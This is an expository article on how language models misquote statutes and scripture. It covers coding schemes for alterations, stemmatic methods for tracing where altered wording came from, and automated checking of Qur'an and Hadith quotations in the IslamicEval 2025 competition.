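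Error types are easier to assign when the coder has both wordings. Rdgai, a tool from Robert Turnbull's work on Arabic Gospel manuscripts, uses a language model to classify the difference between two readings. The user defines the categories and labels some pairs of readings by hand. The model then receives the definitions with examples, ten per category by default, and classifies the remaining pairs.

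The sample categories for Arabic in Rdgai's *Preparation* guide are spelling changes and changes to a single minor word, a single major word, or several words. Minor words include conjunctions, prepositions and particles, and a change to one stays in that category even if it substantially affects the meaning. In an English statute, these definitions would put the loss of "not" in the same category as a change from "the" to "a". The categories describe the size of a change, which is easier to agree on than its cause, but severity still has to be judged separately.

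Rdgai's *Validation* guide warns that accuracy depends on the text, the category definitions and the model, and tells users to measure it for each document. By default, the tool uses half of the human labels as examples and tests the model on the other half. Its report shows which categories the model confuses, and a language model then suggests clearer definitions and points out inconsistent human labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) performed best in a preliminary evaluation on the Arabic texts, but good accuracy on those texts would not guarantee good accuracy on tenancy law.

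Agreement about error types has to be measured separately from agreement about wording. In *Testing stemmata against the evidence* (Jurczak, 2026), AI agents twice transcribed the list of variants from an edition of a saint's life, and the two versions agreed in 99.6% of cells. But the agents were recording which manuscripts have which readings, which is a different task from deciding whether a missing phrase was skipped by accident or cut deliberately.

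Wilson defends the classification by effect as rigorous, citing similar results across chapters. A second coder would be a better check, because one coder with a steady bias would also get similar results in every chapter. Testers could also measure coders' accuracy on alterations of known type. In *Simulating Complex Immediate Textual Variation with Large Language Models*, Aguilar-Canto, Espinosa-Juarez and Calvo instructed models to alter texts by omission, paraphrase and biased paraphrase. Coders could classify a mixture of such changes without seeing the instructions. Their scores would measure how well they recognise planted changes, though spontaneous ones may be less distinct.

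### A short coding scheme

A workable scheme has four fields for each alteration. The first records the operation (omission, addition, substitution or transposition). The second records any visible trigger, such as a repeated phrase nearby, a parallel passage or another edition. The third describes the effect, and the fourth gives the error type, which can be "unexplained". As with severity, two people should fill in the fields separately and report their agreement on each one, since they will probably agree more often about the operation than about the type.

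The invented provision below comes from the same sort of tenancy act as the earlier examples.

> The landlord shall inspect the dwelling before the tenant leaves the dwelling, shall forthwith send the tenant a list of any damage, and shall return the deposit within thirty days after the tenancy ends.

A model that has the whole act in its input is asked for the exact text and returns this:

> The landlord shall inspect the dwelling, shall immediately send a list of any damage to the tenant, and shall return the deposit within thirty days after the lease ends.

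A word-by-word comparison finds 13 edits against 34 reference words, an error rate of 38%. A coder would find only four alterations, because words that change together count as one. The choice of unit also matters in manuscript studies, where Jurczak points out that when an editor splits one rewritten sentence into several entries, a method that treats those entries as independent counts the same change several times.

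| Alteration | Operation | Visible trigger | Effect | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "before the tenant leaves the dwelling" is missing | Omission | "the dwelling" stands just before the gap and at its end | The inspection has no deadline | Skip between similar endings |
| "forthwith" became "immediately" | Substitution | "Forthwith" is old-fashioned | Neutral | Modernising |
| "the tenant" moved after "damage" | Transposition | None | Could be read as injury to the tenant | Transposition |
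| "tenancy" became "lease" | Substitution | Section 31 of the act has "after the lease ends" | May move the deadline | Disputed |

The label for the omission is only probable. Wilson found no similar beginnings or endings to explain 124 of 323 longer omissions (38%), so coders should not assume that every gap is a skip. A matching phrase can also occur by chance, since statutes often repeat phrases such as "the dwelling". A tester could delete random stretches of the same length from the act and count how many fit the pattern. If many do, the match is weak evidence of a skip.

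Two coders could reasonably disagree about "lease". One might call it assimilation, because section 31 contains the same phrase. The other might call it a synonym, because people often use "lease" and "tenancy" interchangeably and the model could have made the swap without section 31. The swap has practical consequences under either label, since a tenancy can continue after a written lease has run out.

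Another experiment might settle the matter. The tester can run the request, say, 50 times with section 31 in the input and 50 times without it. If "lease" becomes much rarer without section 31, assimilation is the better label. If it appears about as often, section 31 probably had little to do with the change, unless the model had also learned that section in training. Until someone runs the test, the coders should record both labels and count the case as disputed in the model's profile.

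## Tracing altered wording with stemmatic methods

If two chatbots put the same wrong word in the same verse, they may both have learned it from one faulty copy, or each may have made the change independently. Editors of old texts face the same problem when two manuscripts share an error, and they address it by drawing a stemma, a tree that shows which copies descend from which. Collin and Schlyter published the first printed stemma in 1827 with a collection of old Swedish laws. Hoenen (2025), in *LLM-Mining Pre-Stemmatological Philological Literature*, suggests that family trees of Nordic nobles gave them the idea.

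Researchers have tested stemmatic methods on hand-copied texts. They have also worked out which language models descend from which, using short continuations and answers to quiz questions. None of these tests used models' quotations of scripture, law or standards, so applying the method to such quotations is still a proposal.

### Why only shared errors count

The common-error method, usually credited to the nineteenth-century German philologist Karl Lachmann, groups copies by the errors they share. If two copies have the same unusual error, they probably got it from a common source. Copies can share the correct wording without being related, since every careful copy has it.

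Suppose four outputs reproduce the same section of a law, and a tester compares them at six places. In the table, 0 means the wording matches the reference edition and 1 means it differs.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

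A and B share departures at places 1 and 2, and C and D share one at place 4. The other three departures each occur in a single output, so they don't help with grouping. The simplest tree looks like this, with the number of each place written where the change happens:

```
reference --+-- 1, 2 --+------ A
            |          +-- 3 - B
            |
            +-- 4 -----+-- 5 - C
                       +-- 6 - D
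```

This tree needs six changes. Pairing A with C and B with D would need nine, because the changes at places 1, 2 and 4 would each have to happen twice.

Counting all agreements instead of shared errors can give the wrong answer. If B had eight more errors of its own, the comparison would cover 14 places. A would then agree with C at ten places and with B at only five, but the two shared departures would still be the best clue that A and B are related. Every departure in A is also in B, so B could be a copy of A.

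If a seventh place has "tenancy" in the reference and "lease" in both A and C, the original tree needs two changes to explain it, and the tree that pairs A with C needs one. The totals become eight and ten, so the original tree still needs fewer changes overall, but this variant conflicts with it. The same change may have occurred independently in A and C (coincident error), or one of them may have drawn on a second source that had "lease" (contamination). We can't tell which from a single variant.

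How much a shared variant proves depends on how readily copyists make that change. Suppose each copyist makes it with probability *q* and nobody ever corrects it. Two independent copies will both have it with probability *q*². If the two copies share an exemplar, either the exemplar already had the change, or it did not and both copyists made it. Dividing the second probability by the first gives:

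(q + (1 − q)q²) / q² = 1/q + 1 − q

A shared exemplar makes two copies about 1,000 times as likely to agree on a change that one copyist in a thousand would make, but only 2.5 times as likely to agree on a change that half of all copyists would make. Manuscript editors have to guess this rate, *q*, but people testing language models can measure it by having unrelated models copy the same passage many times.

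### Building a tree by computer

Four copies can be split into two pairs in only three ways, but the number of possible trees grows very fast as copies are added. Ten manuscripts have 102,515,201,984 possible trees (Hoenen, 2022, *Can the Language of the Collation Be Translated into the Language of the Stemma?*). Software therefore needs a rule for scoring trees and usually a shortcut for searching them.

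Parsimony methods choose the tree with the fewest changes, as in the example above, but several trees often tie. *A digital perspective on the role of a stemma in material-philological transmission studies* (2025), which covers the manuscripts of an Old Norse saga, suggests viewing the tied trees separately or merging them into a consensus. It treats the result as a starting point for the researcher's own judgement.

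Distance methods start by counting the differences between each pair of copies. In the six-place example, A and B differ at one place, C and D at two, and every other pair at four or five. Neighbour joining, a common distance method, builds the tree by repeatedly joining two copies or groups, and allows for copies with many errors of their own. But the totals don't show which differences were shared errors.

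Bayesian methods start with assumptions about how readings change during copying and then calculate how probable each tree is:

P(tree | readings) ∝ P(readings | tree) × P(tree)

Bayesian phylogenetic methods produce many possible trees with a probability for each, so a researcher can see which groups of texts are uncertain. These probabilities are only as reliable as the assumptions about how the texts were copied.

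To compare methods, researchers need a text whose copying history they know. They make one by having volunteers copy a text by hand and recording who copied from whom. One of these artificial traditions consists of 21 English copies of a passage from the medieval romance *Parzival*. Hoenen removed one copy at a time and trained a neural network on the rest to work out where the removed copy belonged. The network placed nine of 12 copies correctly and narrowed another down to two places. It learned from copies of the same text, so it would need to be retrained for a new one.

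Jurczak compared more methods in November 2026, using Heinrichi, a Finnish text that volunteers had copied to make 37 witnesses, and a life of St Donatus in 54 medieval manuscripts. The true history of the Donatus manuscripts is unknown, so the results for that text could only be compared with the 12 manuscript families in the editor's own stemma.

| Method | Heinrichi: match with the true tree, out of 100 | Donatus: editor's families recovered, out of 12 |
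|---|---|---|
| Neighbour joining | 67.9 | 8 |
| Parsimony | 81.7 | 9 |
| Bayesian | 82.2 | 8 |
| Exact optimisation | 79.1–82.3 | 8–10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, a language model | 82.0–84.2 | 8–9 |

The distance method did clearly worse than the others on the text with a known history. The Bayesian score is less certain than it looks because the run ended before the software reached a stable answer.

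Claude Fable 5.2 received the same table of readings with the manuscripts' names hidden. It did as well as the specialised methods, though it may have recognised the Finnish text, which is public. The other language models that returned a tree scored 7 to 30 points below exact optimisation. Models gave poor reasons for their trees. Jurczak checked 306 pieces of evidence from eight models, and only 41% were readings that the manuscripts the model cited shared with no others.

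### Exact optimisation

Jurczak's own method treats every shared departure as a vote for a family. Two families conflict if they overlap and neither contains the other. The software then finds the set of families with the most votes and no conflicts:

maximise the sum of w(f) × y(f), with y(f) + y(g) ≤ 1 for every conflicting pair f and g

Here *w* is the number of votes for a family, and *y* is 1 if the software keeps the family and 0 if it does not. In the seven-place example, the family AB has two votes, and CD and AC have one each. AC conflicts with both AB and CD, so the best set is AB and CD, with three votes.

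"Exact" means that no other set has more votes, not that the method has found the true tree. On Heinrichi, 12 trees tied for the most votes, and they matched the true tree about as well as the parsimony tree did.

The method is more useful for checking an existing stemma. For each family, it reports how many readings support it, how many votes go to conflicting families, and how often it survives when the software resamples the readings. One pair of Donatus manuscripts had 188 supporting readings, while the editor's largest family, with 29 manuscripts, had none. A large family can easily have no support, because a shared reading no longer counts if even one member departs from it. An editor would still want to recheck that part of the tree.

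Later scholarship gives Jurczak's method some support. The historian Theodor Mommsen drew a stemma for a history of the Goths in 1882, and the method cast doubt on it at two points. A modern editor, working with a manuscript that Mommsen did not know, had already revised the stemma at the same two points. Jurczak read that edition only after getting the results.

An auditor could ask for the same three figures when someone claims that several models learned a verse from the same faulty copy. The auditor could then distinguish a claim based on one shared word from one based on 50.

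### Bédier's objection

In 1928 the French medievalist Joseph Bédier pointed out that 105 of the 110 stemmata he had collected divided into two branches at the top. He found this hard to believe and suspected the editors' method.

An editor who doesn't have the original can choose the wording that most branches share, so the number of branches matters. Without the reference line in the example, an editor would see that A and B have one wording at place 1 and C and D have another. The tree has two branches, so the wordings are tied and the editor is free to choose either. A third independent branch would break the tie. Bédier preferred to pick one good manuscript and follow it.

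One reply is that losing most manuscripts usually leaves a stemma with two branches. Camps and colleagues simulated manuscripts being copied and destroyed at random, at rates chosen to fit Old French tales of chivalry. The top had two branches in 60% to 64% of the simulated stemmata, compared with 77% of 117 real stemmata (uncertainty range 65% to 86%). Loss can therefore explain most of the pattern, but perhaps not all of it.

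Jurczak found a larger excess of two-branched stemmata in two series of Latin texts from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, where 90 of 94 stemmata had two branches at the top. Three editors drew 70 of the 94, so the count may reflect their habits. Jurczak then examined 14 texts whose editors had published enough variants to test the top division. The variants supported the division in four texts, contradicted it in four and left it undecided in six.

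The methods also create extra branches. Suppose three scribes copy the same original independently. In a long text, two of them will almost certainly make the same mistake somewhere, and software that keeps every compatible family will then group those two as a family. To prevent this, Jurczak accepts a family only if it has more support than chance agreements would produce.

Mistaking chance agreements for shared ancestry is a bigger problem with language models than with manuscripts. Dozens of models may each have learned a verse from good copies, in which case the correct diagram is a star with every model attached directly to the original. Software without a threshold could turn a few chance agreements into an elaborate family tree. Choosing between two branches matters less for models, because the tester can usually look up the right wording.

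### Six models as copyists

Aguilar-Canto and colleagues ran the only experiment here that treats language models as scribes, testing how well a lost original can be recovered from their copies. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku write 100 news items about invented events and six other models paraphrase them. In a further test, three of the six gave the news a negative slant and the other three a positive one.

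The team turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured how close the copies were to the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They also combined all the copies of a text into one median embedding.

| Compared with the original | Paraphrase | Slanted paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all copies | 0.961 | 0.980 |
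| Llama 3 | 0.954 | 0.945 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.895 | 0.981 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.845 | 0.870 |

For plain paraphrase, the median was slightly closer to the original than the best single model, Llama 3, but the difference was not statistically significant. For slanted paraphrase, Phi-4 mini was level with the median. The team links this to Bédier's advice to follow the best copy. But the best model in one test was among the weaker ones in the other, so someone without the original would not have known which model to follow.

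The experiment compares meanings, so it can't show whether anyone could recover the exact words. A median embedding contains no words. Each model also copied directly from the source, so there was no chain of copies to reconstruct. A test of wording would build a text from the most common reading at each place and compare it with the original word by word.

### Which edition or web copy the wording came from

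People may want to know where a model learned a text, whether two models are related, or which model first produced a misquotation. Each question requires different data to answer.

To find the edition, a tester needs the full text of every candidate edition and the model's probability for each token. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, developed a way to do this without access to the training data. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

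perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens) )

Researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and calculated each model's average perplexity for every month. The month with the lowest perplexity shows which version the model learned best. For three models trained only on the Pile, a public dataset, perplexity was lowest around March 2020, the date of the dataset's Wikipedia copy.

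Other models matched older versions than their documentation implied. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best matched versions from 2019. FalconRW's developers left out Wikipedia's own site, yet the model still matched versions from around January 2020 because other sites had reposted the articles. Cheng and colleagues traced such mismatches to old pages in new web crawls and to near-copies that the developers' duplicate filters missed. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) has since applied the method to five more models.

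The method should also work on statutes, since they too have dated versions, but none of these studies tested this. A single section would give a much weaker signal than 5,000 articles. If two versions differ only in "shall" and "must", the result depends on one or two tokens, and the model may prefer "shall" because it is more common in laws. A tester could check for this by running the same comparison on a model trained before the amendment. If that model has the same preference, the preference is not evidence of which edition the newer model learned.

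Finding the web page that an altered wording came from usually requires the model's training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) introduced a tool that searches the full training data of the open OLMo models for word sequences from an answer, which takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. Most commercial developers keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot search it this way.

Even when the training data is available, a match may mislead. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that OLMoTrace joins overlapping matches, so no single document may contain the whole highlighted passage. A verse blended from two translations could therefore look as if it had been copied, already blended, from one source.

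Altered wording is harder to trace than exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The new names broke long matches into short ones that many files shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point scale than a tool that looks for overall overlap. For a misquoted law, searching for the wrong words and the words next to them would probably work better than searching for the whole sentence.

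*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) describes a successful search of this kind. The researchers traced "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that has appeared in 22 scientific papers, to two articles from the 1950s, where scanning software had read straight across two columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron". They then gave several models the beginning of the original passages. GPT-3 and later models completed them with the nonsense phrase, while GPT-2 and BERT did not. By comparing what was known about each model's training data, the researchers identified Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, as the most likely source.

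The phrase arose again in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. Even an error this strange can therefore have two independent origins, and a stemma based on it alone would wrongly connect them.

### Whether two models share a parent or a source

Developers often make a new model by training an existing one further, so the new model inherits much of its parent's behaviour. Two models can also resemble each other because they learned from the same web pages. Stemmatic methods detect inheritance from a parent model more easily than shared training data.

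*PhyloLM* (2024) uses neighbour joining to draw family trees of models, comparing the first few characters they produce when continuing the same texts. On five models with a known history, it recovered the correct tree. With a set of prompts about code, it got the branches right but chose the wrong model as the ancestor. The tree also puts every model at the end of a branch, even one like Mistral 7B, whose descendants are in the same tree. *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (2013) raises the same objection to using biological tree methods on manuscripts, since the common ancestors in biology are usually extinct, whereas a manuscript may survive alongside its copies.

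*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, July 2026) presents a test of model ancestry named after the manuscript method. It uses models' answers to multiple-choice questions and doesn't look at copied text. To build a test for one model, the software starts with 3,000 questions and picks 40 that the model gets wrong. The model must clearly prefer the same wrong answer when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model must rarely give that answer. The software then puts the 40 questions to a second model and counts how often it makes the same mistakes.

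The selection follows the common-error rule, and the team measured how much each step helped. They tested 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. The table shows the share of related pairs the test found while mislabeling at most 1% of unrelated pairs.

| How the 40 questions were chosen | Related pairs found |
|---|---|
| At random | 14% |
| Only questions the first model got wrong | 44% |
| Only stable, clear and unusual wrong answers | 67% |
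| The best of those | 88% |

Shared errors identified related models far better than shared answers in general, and unusual errors did better still. This is the best evidence so far that the logic of the common-error method applies to language models, but it does not show that wrong words in quotations would work as well as wrong answers in a quiz.

The result was similar when the team changed the second model's instructions or sampling settings. The test needs the first model's token probabilities, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to answer them differently. Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn against using the score as the only basis for an accusation. If an investigator checks 100 models and only one is a descendant, the test will produce about one false alarm and have an 88% chance of finding the descendant, so a positive result would be right less than half the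 time.

Models without a common parent also share many errors. On questions about Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, forecast the outcomes of 568 events, and the correlation between their errors was 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs as causes.

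Close agreement does not prove descent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was 99.87% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated link. They may have an undisclosed connection, but the figure alone can't establish it. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

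Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, used shared errors to sort models into a taxonomy. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that, for 30 models, PhyloLM's family distances did not help explain shared wrong answers after accounting for another measure of similarity. Family ties could still be a cause, because that other measure may already reflect them.

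To apply the method to quotations, a tester would need several hundred passages recited by both models, the same passages from models known to be unrelated, and the text of every common edition. Obscure passages would be best, since models alter them more often. The tester would discard any wording found in a published edition or in the unrelated models' answers. If the two models still shared many alterations, they would probably have a parent model or a faulty source in common. An old web page with the same wrong words would point to the faulty source.

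A trial would be easy to set up, because many open models have documented parents. The tester could build a family tree from the models' misquotations alone and compare it with the documented one.

### Which model produced a circulating misquotation

Suppose an altered verse is spreading on social media and someone wants to know which chatbot it came from. The investigator needs the exact wording, its earliest dated appearance and many answers from each model that was available at the time. None of the studies above attempts this for a quotation, but the calculation is straightforward:

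P(model | wording) ∝ P(wording | model) × the model's share of requests for that verse

The second factor, how often people ask each model for the verse, is easy to forget. If model X produces the altered verse in 30% of its answers and model Y in 3%, but people ask Y for the verse nine times as often, the chance that an altered copy came from X rather than Y is only 53%. Providers know how many requests they receive, but outsiders mostly don't.

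The investigator also has to check whether a person started the misquotation. If a search of older books and web pages finds the same wording, the chatbot may have learned it from there.

Timing can also make it hard to identify the model that introduced a misquotation. Once the misquotation is online, later models may learn it, as they learned "vegetative electron microscopy", so a model that repeats it today may not have introduced it. The original model may no longer be available. For example, an investigator in 2025 could not have used the chatbots that WS-DL tested to reproduce the wrong word order from 2023 in verse 17:81 of the Qur'an.

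A saved chat log with the date and the model's name would settle most cases much faster than a stemma. Without such a log, the investigator can usually say only that some models are more likely sources than others.

### How models differ from scribes

Smoothing often leads different tools to make the same error independently. A program that groups copies by shared departures would put several tools from the DAISY test in one family because they all corrected "theme" to "them", although each did so on its own when reading the same page. Mistral OCR turned Portapique into "Portuguese". If a second tool had done the same, a common source would be worth investigating.

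Models also mix their sources far more than most scribes did. *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* describes a stemma as a network in which a copy can have several parents, which suits a model trained on thousands of copies of a text. For manuscripts, scholars sometimes build a separate tree for each part of the text to find where a scribe began copying from a different manuscript. GPT-4o mini switched between translations within a single verse, so each source may supply too few words to build a tree.

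Mixed editions can also create false families. Six models gave "have drunk" in Obadiah 1:16, which is a shared error when compared with the New International Version, but the wording could have come from a different Bible. The same thing happens with manuscripts. In Bédier's own test case, a medieval French poem in seven manuscripts, Jurczak found that the variants clearly established the groups, but the position of the original depended on which readings were counted as correct.

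Random sampling complicates the comparison further, because a model has no single text to compare. Suppose two unrelated models write "lease" for "tenancy" in 80% and 76% of their answers. A tester who sent each model one request would find them sharing the error 61% of the time. A tester who sent each fifty requests would find that both make it often, as one would expect of a common synonym. Testers should also avoid counting several answers from one model as separate witnesses, since they all come from the same training.

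The largest difference from manuscript work is that the original text usually still exists. Checkers can compare a quotation with it directly, so a stemma is worth building only to find out where an error came from.

There are exceptions, such as a technical standard that the tester can't afford to buy. Even then, the Colombian test suggests that it is risky to ask several models for the clause and accept the wording that most of them give. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but the others often outvoted it by making the same mistake.

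## Catching and preventing altered quotations in use

Software can check a chatbot's quotations before the user sees them if it has the official text. It has to find each quotation, identify the passage and edition, retrieve the official wording, compare the two, and then accept the quotation, correct it or withhold it. The software can miss an altered quotation at any of these steps. In a safer design, the software inserts the official text, so the model never writes the quotation itself.

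Most of the evidence comes from Arabic answers that quote the Qur'an and the Hadiths (reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and actions). The steps would be the same for a statute or a standard, but the error rates could be very different.

### Checking a quotation step by step

Quotation marks and phrases such as "God Almighty said" make a quotation easy to find. ElKoumy, Allam and colleagues (2025), in *TCE at IslamicEval 2025*, prompted a language model with the trigger words and citation patterns that usually accompany religious quotations. A verse included in a sentence without these cues is much easier to miss. Short phrases are also difficult because they may not be quotations. "Praise be to God" opens the second verse of the Qur'an, but Arabic speakers also say it every day. In a legal answer, "within thirty days" could come from the act or from the model's own summary.

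Searching an answer for quotations can introduce errors. Omayrah, Alkhereyf and colleagues (2025), in *HUMAIN at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task 1*, had a model rewrite the whole answer with brackets around each quotation. Models can change words as they copy, so the team's software aligned the copy with the original answer and marked the quotations there. Without that step, the model might correct a misquoted verse while copying it, and the checker would then approve wording that the user never received.

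The software can identify a passage by its reference or by its words, and either can mislead. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) reports that AI answers often cited Hadiths without giving the book, chapter or number. *Visual Sanad* (2026) tested whether models that read images could spot false Qur'an citations. Strong models could, but many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tended to accept citations as valid.

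Checking a quotation by searching for its words is unreliable when two passages are nearly identical. Verses 6:151 and 17:31 of the Qur'an both forbid killing children because of poverty, but the first has "We provide for you and for them" and the second has "We provide for them and for you". If a model swaps these phrases, software that searches the whole Qur'an will find the swapped phrase in the other verse and accept the misquotation. The software should look up the reference as well as the words, and flag any conflict. For a statute, the software also needs a date, because the old and current versions may share most of their wording.

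The comparison can be too strict or too lenient. Omayrah and colleagues accepted a Qur'an quotation if it was at least 90% similar to the stored text, because the same verse can have more than one valid spelling. On the development data, which teams used to tune their systems, this method classified 91% of Qur'an quotations correctly, compared with 88% for strict matching. But a long sentence that is missing only the word "not" could still pass this check. Converting both texts to one spelling and then requiring an exact match would be safer.

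### How many quotations were wrong in IslamicEval 2025

Mubarak and colleagues organised IslamicEval 2025, a competition for software that does this kind of checking. They asked six models to answer 251 Arabic questions about Islam, citing evidence from the Qur'an and Hadiths. Experts in Islamic studies then marked every passage that seemed intended as a verse or Hadith and labelled it correct or incorrect. They supplied the right text for each incorrect quotation, or wrote "Wrong" if they could find no valid correction.

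The experts marked a quotation as incorrect if it contained even one mistake. Leaving out part of a verse or Hadith counted as a mistake, as did a wrong vowel mark, but omitting vowel marks did not. The experts ignored verse numbers. Only one person annotated each answer, although the organisers reviewed the development and test data several times.

| Model | Verses quoted | Correct | Hadiths quoted | Correct |
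|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 1,104 | 84.1% | 654 | 59.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned, with retrieval | 1,634 | 82.0% | 467 | 63.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 548 | 65.3% | 372 | 38.2% |
| Jais 13B | 151 | 41.7% | 83 | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 379 | 6.9% | 55 | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 797 | 4.8% | 564 | 0.5% |

These rates imply that 1,860 of the 4,613 verses (40%) and 1,344 of the 2,195 Hadiths (61%) were wrong in total. These totals are a poor guide to current chatbots because all six models were small and two of them got almost everything wrong.

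With retrieval, the fine-tuned Gemma model quoted much more accurately, but its answers became almost five times as long and contained more than twice as many quotations. The number of wrong quotations per answer therefore rose slightly, from 1.7 to 1.9.

### How well the checking systems did

The competition had separate tasks for finding quotations, deciding whether they were correct (validation) and correcting the wrong ones. Each task used 104 test answers, and the teams had the official texts. The score for finding quotations is a character-level F1 averaged over verses, Hadiths and other text. The score for the other two tasks is accuracy.

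| Team | Finding | Validation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BurhanAI | 90.1% | 88.6% | 66.6% |
| HUMAIN | 87.2% | 86.1% | 68.2% |
| TCE | 86.1% | 89.8% | – |
| Isnad AI | 67.0% | – | – |
| mucAI | 44.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 36.2% | 70.0% | 67.5% |

The baseline always gives the same answer: that the text contains no quotations, that every quotation is correct, or that no error has a correction.

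Al Adel, Soliman and colleagues (2025), in *BurhanAI at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task*, got the best score for finding quotations by giving OpenAI's o4-mini a tool for running code. Models are bad at counting characters, so the code found where each quotation began and ended. Isnad AI trained its system on verses and Hadiths placed in templates with common introductions, and scored much lower. Mubarak and colleagues concluded that lists of rules and patterns cannot cover the many ways models introduce and distort quotations.

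The validation percentages are consistent with a test of 570 quotations, of which TCE judged 512 correctly, BurhanAI 505 and HUMAIN 491. On those counts, the top two were only seven quotations apart, which may be due to chance.

Accuracy also does not show which kinds of mistakes a checker makes. On the development data, ElKoumy and colleagues' best setup, which used GPT-4o, recognised 98.6% of the correct quotations, but its published scores imply that it also accepted about one in five of the wrong ones. The smaller Gemma 12B accepted about three in five. ElKoumy and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes accept false text because it resembles real scripture.

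Their design may have made this worse. The model compared each quotation with one retrieved passage at a time, and the software stopped as soon as the model reported a match. Each extra passage therefore gave the model another chance to accept a wrong quotation. If that chance were 5% per passage and the errors were independent, the overall chance across five passages would be 23%.

A checker like this would also raise false alarms. If 20 out of 1,000 quotations were altered, a checker with GPT-4o's error rates would catch about 16 of them and miss four, but it would reject about 14 correct quotations. Nearly half of its warnings would be wrong, so users might learn to ignore them.

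IslamicEval also had a task on finding passages that answer a question. The best of eight teams scored only 0.34 out of 1. Human specialists often disagreed about which passages contained an answer, with agreement (kappa) of 0.28 for the Qur'an and 0.24 for Hadiths. Checking that a quotation is exact is evidently much easier than checking that it supports the answer.

The organisers addressed this in the second edition. *Call for Participation* (Magdy, 2026) lists a new task of judging whether a citation is relevant to the question. Systems must also check who is said to have passed on a Hadith and which source the answer names.

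### Why correction is hardest

HUMAIN had the best correction score but barely beat the baseline of answering "no correction" every time. The percentages fit a test of 308 wrong quotations, of which HUMAIN got 210 right, the baseline 208 and BurhanAI 205. Al Adel and colleagues also gave GPT-5 the official texts and a tool for searching them, but it got only 188 right.

The baseline is so high because the annotators found no valid correction for about two thirds of the wrong quotations. Most of these were invented, while the remaining third were altered from real passages, including verses cut short. A correction system has to tell the two kinds apart, find the real passage for each altered quotation and reproduce it in full. Validation is simpler because it can reject a quotation for any difference from the official text, without identifying the intended passage.

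Omayrah and colleagues first looked for an exact match, then looked for similar wording, and finally used a model to compare meanings. They found it hardest to correct quotations that retold a real verse in very different words. Comparing wording misses these matches, but comparing meanings can match an invented verse to a real one.

A wrong correction may do more harm than the original error, because the user would receive a genuine verse, complete with vowel marks, that might have little to do with the answer. Software should therefore correct a quotation automatically only when the reference and most of the words match the same passage. Otherwise, it could withhold the quotation and link to the likely source.

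### Withholding doubtful corrections

*When the Model Shouldn't Cite* (Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, 2026) extended the correction task by letting the system abstain. The system combined seven runs from different model families and measured the share of runs that disagreed with the majority answer for each quotation. If five of the seven restore the same verse, for example, two sevenths disagree. The system withheld its answer when this share was above a threshold.

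They chose the threshold on a separate part of the data, using an upper limit on the error rate among the answers that the system would still give. The limit has to allow for the number of thresholds tried, because one of them might look good by luck. If *m* is the number of thresholds and a threshold leaves *n* answers with no errors, the 95% limit is:

1 − (0.05/m)^(1/n)

For 30 answers without an error, the limit is 9.5% with one threshold and 14.2% with five. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

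On the development data, the system beat the leaderboard score once it withheld 14% of its answers, and it reached 94% accuracy when it withheld 44%. The leaderboard score comes from different test data, so the comparison is rough.

| Out of 100 wrong quotations | Handled correctly | Handled wrongly | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering, at HUMAIN's 68.2% accuracy | 68 | 32 | 0 |
| Withholding 44% of answers | 53 | 3 | 44 |

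Withholding would avoid about 29 errors but lose about 15 correct answers. That is probably worthwhile for scripture or law, where a user can look up a missing passage but may never question a wrong one.

The 94% includes cases where the system correctly reports that a quotation has no valid correction, so it doesn't show how many altered verses the system restored. If all seven runs return the same wrong verse, the system will detect no disagreement and present that verse as the correction.

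### Checking without the official text

Without an official text to compare against, software can only look for words that seem wrong in context. Logion, the project behind Brooks and colleagues' work on Psellos, does this for premodern Greek, but the best detector was only slightly better than chance at finding copyists' errors.

A detector that looks for improbable words would probably do worse on chatbots' alterations, because models tend to replace unusual wording with something more common. If a model changes "denturist" to "dentist", the wrong word is more probable than the right one, so the detector would pass the altered text and might flag the original.

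Similarly, a model that checks its own quotation without looking up the source relies on the same memory that produced the quotation. If the model learned the wrong wording, it will probably miss the error.

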